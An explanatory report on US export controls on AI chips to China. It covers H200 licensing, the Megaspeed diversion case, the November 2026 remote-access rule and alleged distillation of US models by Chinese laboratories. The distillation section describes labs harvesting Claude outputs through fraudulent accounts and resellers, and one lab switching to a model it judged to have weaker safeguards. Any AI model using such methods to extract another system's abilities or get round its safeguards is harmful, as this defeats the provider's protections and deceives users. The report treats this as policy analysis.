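Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The figures, released on 19 November, include AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's. The approved buyers include Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. BIS granted the approvals in six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

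Deliveries were much slower. Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's US allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland (James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 each.

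About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's import approval, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). This figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China under export licence in the quarter ending 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Nvidia can't have sold many in earlier quarters if Kessler was right in July. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sold, or the estimate may be too high.

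On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If the Hong Kong stockpile is even roughly as large as reported, Nvidia had a commercial reason to stop. It was also under political pressure over chips diverted to China. Nvidia's board has since reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. In his written testimony to the Senate on 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he defends building the world's AI on American technology but doesn't mention the H200 or any plan to resume shipments.

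### Revenue and dependence

One argument for selling is that Chinese customers help pay for American research. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, written when the 2023 controls were new, warned that lost sales in China could eventually make US chip companies less competitive. Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China in the year to January 2025, or 13% of its revenue. The argument is much weaker for Nvidia now. Its licensed sales to China were 2% of its $115.8 billion revenue in the latest quarter, when it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders (Nvidia, 2026). With that much cash to spare, it is not cutting research for lack of Chinese customers. Full access would be worth more, since the 3.4 million chips requested would sell for about $100 billion at $30,000 each. Smaller American suppliers may also depend more on China than Nvidia does.

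The argument about dependence is stronger. If Chinese companies can keep buying from Nvidia, fewer of them will rewrite their CUDA software for Huawei's CANN, and Huawei will have fewer customers to find faults in its chips and pay for the next one. Huang says restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). If Chinese companies remain dependent on Nvidia, Washington could also threaten to cut off sales later.

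Beijing seems to believe this argument, which is some evidence for it. Chinese technology companies want more computing power, but their government is keeping H200s from them because it does not want to rely on US technology. This also makes the strategy hard to carry out, because the United States can't make China buy enough chips to become dependent on them.

Selling H200s reduces Huawei's sales only if Huawei would otherwise have had chips to sell. Huawei already can't meet demand, so when a company cancels an Ascend order to buy H200s, Huawei can probably sell those chips to another customer. Over several years, weaker demand might still lead Huawei and its suppliers to build fewer plants, though state funding makes them less sensitive to demand.

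### The gain in computing power

Opponents of the sales worry most about what China would gain directly. Moolenaar (2025) warned the commerce secretary about giving China potentially millions of chips that were generations beyond its own. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a House hearing in January that the H200 would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, also opposes selling China powerful chips or the machines to make them. Both Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies, and Nvidia, which profits from supplying them, have a commercial interest in the issue.

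An H200 has about twice the 8-bit computing power of Huawei's Ascend 950DT. If all 879,000 approved chips were H200s, they would match the computing power of about 1.8 million 950DTs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends of all kinds in 2026. The gain in memory would be even larger, because together the H200s would carry 124 million gigabytes of HBM, more than five times as much as the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to build with Chinese HBM this year.

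China has actually received far less. The 80,000 chips implied by Nvidia's revenue would match about 160,000 of Huawei's 950DTs. This is a useful addition for the companies that got them, but only about a tenth of Huawei's expected output by number.

Opponents also dispute that sales create dependence. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) argues that H200s ease the strain on China while it moves to its own chips. A company could train its models on H200s while it rewrites its software for Ascend chips. Buying H200s could therefore delay a company's move to Chinese chips or make it easier, depending on what the company does next.

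### What purchasing data would settle

Orders from individual companies would show which of these is happening. Suppose a company planned to buy 50,000 Ascends, then received 10,000 H200s, which can replace about 20,000 Ascends. If it cut its Ascend order by that number and Huawei could not sell the unwanted Ascends to anyone else, the H200s would displace Chinese chips and add little to China's total computing power. If the company kept its full order, or another buyer took the Ascends it gave up, China would gain the full power of the H200s.

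Researchers would need each company's orders and deliveries by chipmaker, before and after August 2026, along with Huawei's unsold stock and waiting times. They would also need to compare companies that received H200s with similar ones that did not, because Ascend orders are rising anyway. That comparison could still mislead if Beijing approved imports only for companies that promised to buy Chinese chips too. To test the argument about software, they would need the number of new models companies write for CANN. Chinese companies publish almost none of this information.

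Prices suggest a shortage on the mainland. A Chinese university's purchase in October listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). One seller's quote for a server with eight H200s was about three times the price a year earlier. These prices show that companies still want Nvidia's chips. China's import limits probably explain much of the shortage, since many H200s are reportedly waiting in Hong Kong.

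Licensed sales have shown no sign so far of slowing China's move to domestic chips. H200s began arriving only in August, and James says Chinese chips had already cornered the home market by then. Huawei's production for 2026 was also largely settled by that point, and in September the company brought its next Ascend chip forward.

The H20 had longer to affect Huawei, because Nvidia sold it freely from early 2024 until April 2025. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei still increased its output from about 500,000 Ascend chips in 2024 to 805,000 in 2025. But Huawei's output in those years depended more on the foreign dies and memory it could obtain than on how many customers preferred an H20.

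## Megaspeed: diverted chips and rented computing power

BIS licensed Nvidia's H200 sales one application at a time. Chinese companies have also gained access to controlled chips without an export licence, through diversion, which brings the chips into China illegally, and through remote access, which lets a company use chips in a data centre abroad over a network. US export controls largely allowed remote access until 19 November 2026.

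Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, has become the main test case. It bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, and US prosecutors allege that three men diverted servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. If Megaspeed had only rented out chips in south-east Asia, its business would probably have been legal at the time.

### Why renting was legal

BIS advised in January 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules. The law firm Wiley explains the reasoning in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An export happens when goods, software or technology go abroad. A Chinese customer who sends data to a computer in Malaysia and gets back an answer does not receive the chip or the knowledge of how to make it.

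This mattered little while Chinese companies could buy the chips. After October 2022 they could no longer import an H100 but could still rent one in another country. BIS closed a small part of this gap in January 2026, when it required Chinese H200 buyers to run customer checks that would also keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, according to the Federal Register. That condition applied only to chips sold to China under export licence, not to the much larger number in data centres elsewhere.

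### What is known about Megaspeed

The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products in two years. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, that would be about 50,000 chips.

The US Commerce Department, to which BIS belongs, began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 because its monitoring suggested that chips were being diverted. In May 2025 the department asked for records of Nvidia's direct and indirect sales to the company, and a month later Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list. On 24 June 2025 BIS inspected a Megaspeed site, and Singapore police separately interviewed Alice Huang, then the company's chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the case as a criminal investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Megaspeed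 said on 12 November 2026 that it had co-operated with the inspections and hired an American law firm to review its compliance.

The most serious allegation came on 8 December 2026, when prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of Shuwei Shao. They accuse him of conspiring with Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, and Ruei-Tsang Chang to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), the three defendants did so partly for Megaspeed and its customers. Prosecutors had already charged Liaw and Chang in March. Viviani's *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (2026) reports that Shao owns a company that makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems.

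No court has yet tested the allegations in the indictment, and Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants. But the indictment changes the dispute, because the earlier public evidence was consistent with Megaspeed only renting chips to Chinese customers.

### Nvidia's denials and Huang's testimony

Nvidia says the US government never formally warned it about Megaspeed. When Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, BIS had neither put the company on the Entity List nor sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, which tells a seller that it needs an export licence for a particular customer. Nvidia says it stopped voluntarily, but it did so a month after Commerce asked for its sales records, so it must at least have known officials were interested in Megaspeed.

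Jensen Huang has had to answer for these sales in Congress as Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia announced his resignation on 12 November, but the board unanimously reinstated him on 23 November. *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the board said information from the US government had left it confident that he posed no national security risk.

On 1 December two House committees interviewed Huang behind closed doors for 11 or 12 hours. In his prepared statement, he said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that by the end of the day Huang had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted there (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026). Meeks's account does not say that these chips came from Megaspeed. The committee's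 Republicans said Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company, or why it had stopped selling. Huang had previously said with certainty that nobody was smuggling Nvidia's chips to China (CBS News, *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*, 2026).

Huang was more careful in public two days later. He told the Senate Banking Committee that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips, that recent reports had raised further questions, and that Nvidia was still investigating. His statement describes what he believed at the time, so it could be true even if the prosecutors are right. He also denied giving confidential information to Alice Huang, who is not related to him. US officials suspect her of spying for China, and he had an undisclosed relationship with her.

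Huang said that no company could stop smuggling by itself. Nvidia has appointed a chief compliance officer, set up a board committee on export controls, and introduced software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggled chips. Elizabeth Warren, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying repeatedly to justify sales to China, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

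Lawmakers also blame the government. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite warnings from other agencies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting the company sooner. According to Cantwell's letter, Commerce suspended its own inquiry because the Justice Department asked for the case. That may explain some of the delay, since investigators often avoid public steps that would alert a suspect, but not why Commerce imposed no restriction in the first year of its inquiry, when Nvidia was still selling to Megaspeed.

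### Other prosecutions

The New York case is much larger than the earlier ones.

| Case | Alleged or admitted conduct | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| New York: Shao, Liaw and Chang | Conspiracy to divert servers, in a case that Viviani values at $2.5 billion | Indicted in 2026 |
| Texas: Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global | Exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025 | Pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
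| Florida: four people | Alleged exports between September 2023 and November 2025 | Indicted |
| California: two people | Alleged exports of chips worth tens of millions of dollars, including H100s | Arrested in August 2025 |

The Texas figures come from a U.S. Department of Justice statement and are the firmest in the table because Hsu pleaded guilty. But the $160 million includes chips that he and others tried to export, so fewer may have arrived. The department also announced the Florida charges, and Bloomberg Government's *US Charges Chinese Nationals With Nvidia Chips Export Breach* (2025) reported the arrests in California.

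### How much computing power China gained

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by Grunewald and Fist from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide partly because the report draws on public accounts of smuggling, which miss undetected deals and may exaggerate others.

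The prosecutions provide a rough check on the CNAS range. At $30,000 per chip, the $160 million in the Texas case would be about 5,300 chips. At $40,000 per chip, again including a share of the server, the $2.5 billion in the New York case would be about 62,000 chips. If most of those chips reached China, the low end of the CNAS range looks too low, even if the shipments were spread over two or three years. But the $2.5 billion may include servers that never reached China.

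The median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips is large compared with what Huawei could make. An H100 has 2.5 to 3 times the computing power of the Ascend 910B, Huawei's main AI chip in 2024. If all the smuggled chips were H100s, they would match 350,000 to 420,000 of Huawei's. SemiAnalysis put Huawei's total output that year at about 500,000. On the low estimate of 10,000 chips, the smuggled chips would have matched only about 5% of Huawei's output.

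Rented computing power is harder to estimate. BIS did not say how much its new rule would affect, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). A researcher could multiply the number of chips sold to foreign data centres by the share of the chips' time that Chinese companies rent. Nvidia's sales records would help with the number of chips, but only the data centres' operators know how much time Chinese companies rent.

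The amount of computing power Megaspeed rented to Chinese companies is very uncertain. If it kept all of its roughly 50,000 chips abroad and rented them only to Chinese companies, it supplied more than half as much computing power as the 80,000 or so H200s that Nvidia seems to have sold to China under export licence by October 2026. If it had few Chinese customers, it supplied close to none. Any chips that went to China must be left out of the rental total. Otherwise, adding estimates of smuggling and renting could count the same chip twice.

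### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule controls remote access indirectly, through the supply of chips. Anyone who supplies controlled chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs an export licence if they know the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China. Chinese customers don't need permission to log in. The rule treats Hong Kong as part of China and also covers Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo.

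"Significant" means that the chips' total processing performance scores add up to more than 12 million. An H200 scores 15,824, so the limit works out as:

12,000,000 / 15,824 = about 758 H200s

The limit for Nvidia's newer B300, which scores about 54,000, is roughly 222 chips, or just over three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Data centres that share work as a single system count together.

A company can still do useful work below this limit. Training Tencent's Hunyuan-Large took about 2.2 trillion trillion operations, which 758 H200s running at 40% of their peak speed could complete in about 12 weeks. It was a large model for 2024, but the leading models of 2026 take far more computing. The limit should hold back training at the frontier while still allowing research and the training of smaller models.

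According to Morrison Foerster, the control also applies when a data centre changes how it uses chips it already has, even if its operator was not involved in the original export. US-made chips remain under the control after a foreign company builds them into its own servers, however small their share of the value. High-bandwidth memory sold separately is not covered. Commercial recommenders, apparently the systems that choose which products or videos a user sees, are exempt.

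A separate part of the rule requires export licences for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or being transferred within them. BIS chose these countries because it sees a high risk of diversion to China. Companies headquartered in the US and their subsidiaries are exempt, provided the exporter reports the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, unless it will rent more than the permitted amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also restores licence requirements for some other countries that BIS considers risky, and tightens the checks that foundries must make on chip designers.

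| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 19 December 2026 | A 30-day grace period ends for some shipments that were already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies must have an export licence to continue |

The rule may affect past rentals of computing power as well as future ones. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS makes "contestable" assertions in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. Operators who relied on the advice of 2009 and 2014 may therefore have to defend rentals they thought were lawful.

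### China's response and doubts about enforcement

The Chinese foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and accused the United States of applying its laws beyond its borders. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the rule broke understandings between the two governments and promised unspecified "necessary steps" in response, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China has less leverage here than it had over Nexperia, because it can't stop a Malaysian data centre that wants to keep receiving chips from obeying a US rule. It could still retaliate elsewhere, as it did with rare-earth magnets in 2025.

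Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions the choice of countries and whether BIS has the staff to enforce the rule. Remote access is also harder to inspect than diversion. An inspector can count the chips in a building to see whether any are missing, but can't tell from that visit who is using them or who ultimately owns the customer. To find that out, BIS would need the operator's contracts and usage records, and would depend on foreign governments to help get them.

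BIS can't easily take back chips that are already abroad, either. Under the rule, data centres that continue without a licence may "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for operators that plan to buy Nvidia's next chips, but much weaker for others. Megaspeed is not an encouraging precedent, because about two years passed between the start of Commerce's inquiry and the first indictment that mentioned the company.

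The Bureau of Industry and Security normally writes its own rules, but it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written this one, which the bureau still has to enforce. Since the treasury secretary had just criticised the commerce secretary over Megaspeed, this arrangement suggests that the White House no longer trusted Commerce to handle the matter alone.

### What is left when access ends

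A company can gain the use of an advanced chip by buying, renting or copying it, but the method determines what the company keeps if the United States later blocks that method.

| Channel | What the company loses | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | New chips, spare parts and support | The chips it has, which can run for years |
| Rental | All use of the chips | Trained models, software and experience |
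| Copying | Foreign parts and machines that it still needs | Designs, factories and skilled staff |

Diverted chips belong in the first row because they work as well as chips bought legally, though their owner can't count on repairs from Nvidia.

A company that rents chips doesn't keep them, but it can keep the models it trains on them, which may be what it wanted all along. An ordinary 1-gigabit-per-second connection can copy a 70-gigabyte model to China in under ten minutes. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of some models' weights (their stored numbers), but BIS formally removed it in November 2026. Losing access to rented chips in February 2027 therefore won't take existing models away from Chinese companies.

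The new limit on rentals will make the company's next model harder to train, because training a frontier model takes thousands of powerful chips in one place, and the limit makes these difficult to get abroad. The company will also have to find other chips to run its existing models, but that will be easier because Chinese companies already own many H20s and Ascends that can run them.

Renting also reduced the delay that the earlier controls caused for some companies. A company that could rent H100s in Malaysia soon after BIS stopped it from importing them lost little time in training its models, though it may have paid more and had less control over the hardware. For such companies, the delay from the 2022 chip controls may not begin until 2027. Renting didn't give chipmakers such as Huawei comparable relief, because they can't learn how to manufacture a processor by renting one.

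The growth of diversion and renting is better evidence than the takeovers that export controls changed Chinese behaviour. Nobody had a reason to smuggle H100s into China while Nvidia could sell them there, and the alleged shipments in the Florida case began within a year of the October 2022 rule. Renting also has ordinary commercial motives, such as serving users in south-east Asia from a nearby data centre, so the controls can't explain all of it. But in both cases Chinese companies were looking for other ways to use foreign chips, and they didn't learn how to make their own by doing so.

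## DeepSeek and distillation: learning from US models

A company that rents chips abroad still has to develop its own AI model, but it can save much of that work by training the model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. American AI companies and officials accuse Chinese laboratories of distilling US models on a huge scale. DeepSeek, the best known of these laboratories, drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with its cheap and capable models.

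### How a student learns from a teacher

Suppose a student model is poor at arithmetic. Its developer asks a stronger teacher model for 17 × 24, and the teacher writes: 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, total 408. The developer then adjusts the student's weights to make that text more likely. The error for each token is usually:

loss = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

If the student gives "408" a probability of 10%, the loss is 2.3, and if training raises the probability to 60%, the loss falls to 0.5. After thousands of such examples, the student can often also solve 18 × 23, though it may pick up the teacher's mistakes too.

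A model's reasoning is often more useful than its answers for training another model, so some American companies show users only a summary of it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how much protection this gives. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming test, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Both models learned from Claude, so the difference shows the value of the hidden reasoning, not of distillation as a whole.

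AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling another company's model without permission. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and the accused laboratories allegedly gained access through resellers and fraudulent accounts.

Distillation resembles reverse-engineering because both start from a rival's finished product. But an engineer who dismantles a lithography machine can see its parts, while a developer who distils a model sees only its answers, not its weights or training methods. When the original model improves, the developer has to collect new answers to keep up. The Chinese company MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

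### What V3 and R1 cost

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. Its technical report says that it trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, the chips with slower connections that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. The published cost is a simple product:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 an hour = $5.6 million

With 2,048 chips, that is 57 days of work. The report itself says the $5.6 million figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips, which would cost about $61 million at an assumed $30,000 each. It is a reasonable estimate of the rent for one training run, but many people mistook it for the cost of developing the model.

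In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 that reasons at length before it answers. In a *Nature* paper that September, the company said the extra training cost $294,000.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a US government advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, raises a different objection to the V3 figure, calling it misleading because it omits the true cost of data obtained by distillation. DeepSeek itself could have paid little for such data. At $10 per million tokens, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $20,000. But distillation would have spared DeepSeek the cost of the research that American companies paid for to make their models give good answers.

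### DeepSeek's own methods

Much of V3's efficiency came from engineering that DeepSeek could not have learned through distillation, because a teacher model's answers do not show how to run a training cluster. V3 is a mixture of experts that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Other laboratories had built such models, but DeepSeek devised a new way to spread the work evenly among the experts. It also invented a way to compress the data a model stores about earlier text, which leaves more memory for other users' requests.

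DeepSeek did most of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which roughly doubles a chip's peak speed. It also had the chips exchange data while calculating, and set aside 20 of each H800's 132 processing units to manage the traffic. This partly made up for the H800's slow connections.

For R1, DeepSeek used a training method it had published in 2024. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and each answer gets a score relative to the group:

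score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one answer in four is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The right answer scores +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, and training makes the right one more likely. This method doesn't need the second large model that the usual alternative uses to judge how well the first is doing. In an early version of R1, this method alone raised the score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%.

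That step uses no teacher model, but the underlying V3 model may still have learned from American models. DeepSeek said in *Nature* that V3's initial training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. It denied deliberately including such answers at that stage.

By November 2026 DeepSeek had released the weights of a newer model, V4-Pro. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that an open-source project for running models on Huawei's Ascend chips lists support for V4-Pro on several Ascend systems. This doesn't show which chips trained V4-Pro, because running a finished model on Ascends is much easier than training one on them. DeepSeek had earlier tried to train a model on Ascends and failed.

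### The accusations

OpenAI has complained about Chinese distillation since early 2025. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of them and DeepSeek for only 150,000. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of generating another 28.8 million.

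The American agencies' advisory followed on 8 September. It named those four companies along with StepFun and Z.ai, and said they had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Two days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much larger numbers for Claude:

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
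| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate was more than half of Alibaba's, at least in that fortnight. Alibaba's June and September figures can't be added together because they partly cover the same weeks.

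Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot also secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days and showed customers Claude's answers as if they came from its own Kimi model. Some requests contained customers' private data, including material from a Chinese police system.

Anthropic bases its attributions on network addresses, account details and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It says it traced accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The evidence is specific, but it is in the logs of a company that competes with the accused and campaigns for stricter export controls. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from a Washington think tank that shares many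 of Anthropic's concerns, warns that Anthropic's earlier counts are allegations that nobody has independently verified.

The advisory lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But at least eight of them came out after the original R1, and three of those (Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) came out only in August or September 2025. The agencies may mean the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released during 2025. Only the older models on the list, such as GPT-4o, could have contributed to the versions that caused the stir in January. The agencies also infer from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development, but the number of requests doesn't show how much a model learned from them.

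China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September accusation (Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026).

### What the United States has done about it

In April 2026 the White House promised to share information with AI companies, help develop good practice and "explore" ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. In June the government was preparing to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, but held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, is scornful of the April measures and doubts that stronger ones would work. Chinese students, programmers and hobbyists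 also buy access to US models through resellers, at prices as much as 70% to 90% below the official ones. Some resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI laboratories, so a laboratory may not need to contact the American company.

A ban on foreign access would be more effective, but it would also shut out foreign users who aren't distilling the models. The US government briefly put export controls on Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and had lifted them by 30 June. The September advisory relies mainly on the companies, advising them to detect suspicious use, share what they find and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China had threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

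The companies' own defences may have achieved more. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by 90% to 99%. The methods also cost Anthropic revenue, because distillers are paying customers. A cut of that size would have left Alibaba with between 1.5 million and 15 million of its 151 million exchanges. That could still be useful, since DeepSeek used only 800,000 examples when it distilled R1 into smaller models in 2025. Distillers can also switch to other models. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to distil Fable's cybersecurity skills and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model, which it thought had weaker safeguards.

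### How far distillation replaces computing power

DeepSeek's work on those smaller models is the clearest public test of what distillation saves. DeepSeek took a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family and trained one version by trial and error, as with R1, and another on R1's answers. The first scored 47% on the mathematics competition, while the second scored 72.6% with far less computing. But distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, and DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the best existing models would still take stronger base models and more trial and error.

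The student model also has to be capable already before it can learn much from the answers. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 300 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 50 times as many. A laboratory that uses distillation therefore still has to do most of the main training run. Distillation probably helps most by letting the laboratory skip experiments, because it no longer has to discover for itself what good reasoning looks like. Nobody has published a figure for how much this saves.

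A model also needs chips to serve users, whether or not it was distilled. V3's 671 billion parameters fill 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, so a single copy needs at least five H200s or, in practice, eight H20s. DeepSeek reported using an average of about 1,800 H800s to serve V3 and R1 over one day in February 2025, nearly as many as it had used to train V3. Demand has grown since then, and a Chinese government agency estimates that more than 700 million people in the country had used generative AI by June 2026. A laboratory can use American computing power instead of its own chips by passing requests to Claude, but this works only until Anthropic notices.

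Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because a laboratory short of chips can't make full use of the model outputs it collects. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it. Anthropic also says that the progress of Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on American models, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

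DeepSeek's efficiency methods lower the cost of reaching a given level of ability, but, as with Tencent's techniques, American companies with more chips can use them too. Martijn Rasser of SCSP told The Cipher Brief that efficiency and computing power "aren't substitutes at the frontier". James Sanders of the think tank CNAS expects China to remain a "fast follower" if the United States keeps its lead in computing.

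Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a way to work out how much delay distillation removes. The model treats each route to a capability as having a constant chance of success per year, and adds the chances together:

expected wait = 1 / (sum of the yearly rates)

Commey assumes a total rate of 0.95 for a well-resourced rival, which gives a wait of 1.05 years. If distillation provided 0.45 of that, a figure chosen purely for illustration, closing that route would leave 0.50 and lengthen the wait to two years. The formula assumes that the routes are independent, but a laboratory that distils still needs chips and a base model. Commey notes that a route with several requirements is complete only when the slowest is met. If a laboratory can collect the answers in a month but needs a year to get the chips, distillation takes a year.

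Chinese imitation has spread to AI models while continuing in hardware. Engineers in Shenzhen are still taking lithography parts apart, and an archive of Claude's answers doesn't help them with that work. Export controls only partly explain the distillation. A shortage of chips makes it more attractive, but a laboratory with plenty of chips would also like to skip expensive research.

### Telling copied ability from original research

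SCSP acknowledges that test scores can't distinguish the two, and a model's style can't either. Early users of V3 found that it sometimes called itself ChatGPT, but a model could learn to do this from web pages that quote ChatGPT.

The best evidence would come from the laboratory training two copies of the same base model with the same computing power, one with answers from the American models and one without, and comparing them on tasks that neither had seen. Outsiders can't do this without the laboratory's training data, but they can check whether a published method works without the alleged American teacher model. R1's training method holds up fairly well on this test, because researchers at Berkeley soon reproduced its effect on a small scale. Dates also help, since a model can't have copied an ability from another model that didn't yet exist.

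Anthropic's new defences may provide another test of how much Chinese models relied on Claude. If the reliance was heavy, models released in 2027 should improve more slowly at programming and using software tools, the skills the distillers mostly sought, than at other tasks. The result would be clear only if other American companies also blocked distillers. The November 2026 rule on rented chips complicates the comparison because it could slow the same laboratories at the same time, but a shortage of chips should hold back most of a model's skills, not mainly the ones copied from Claude.

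## What studies of many firms find

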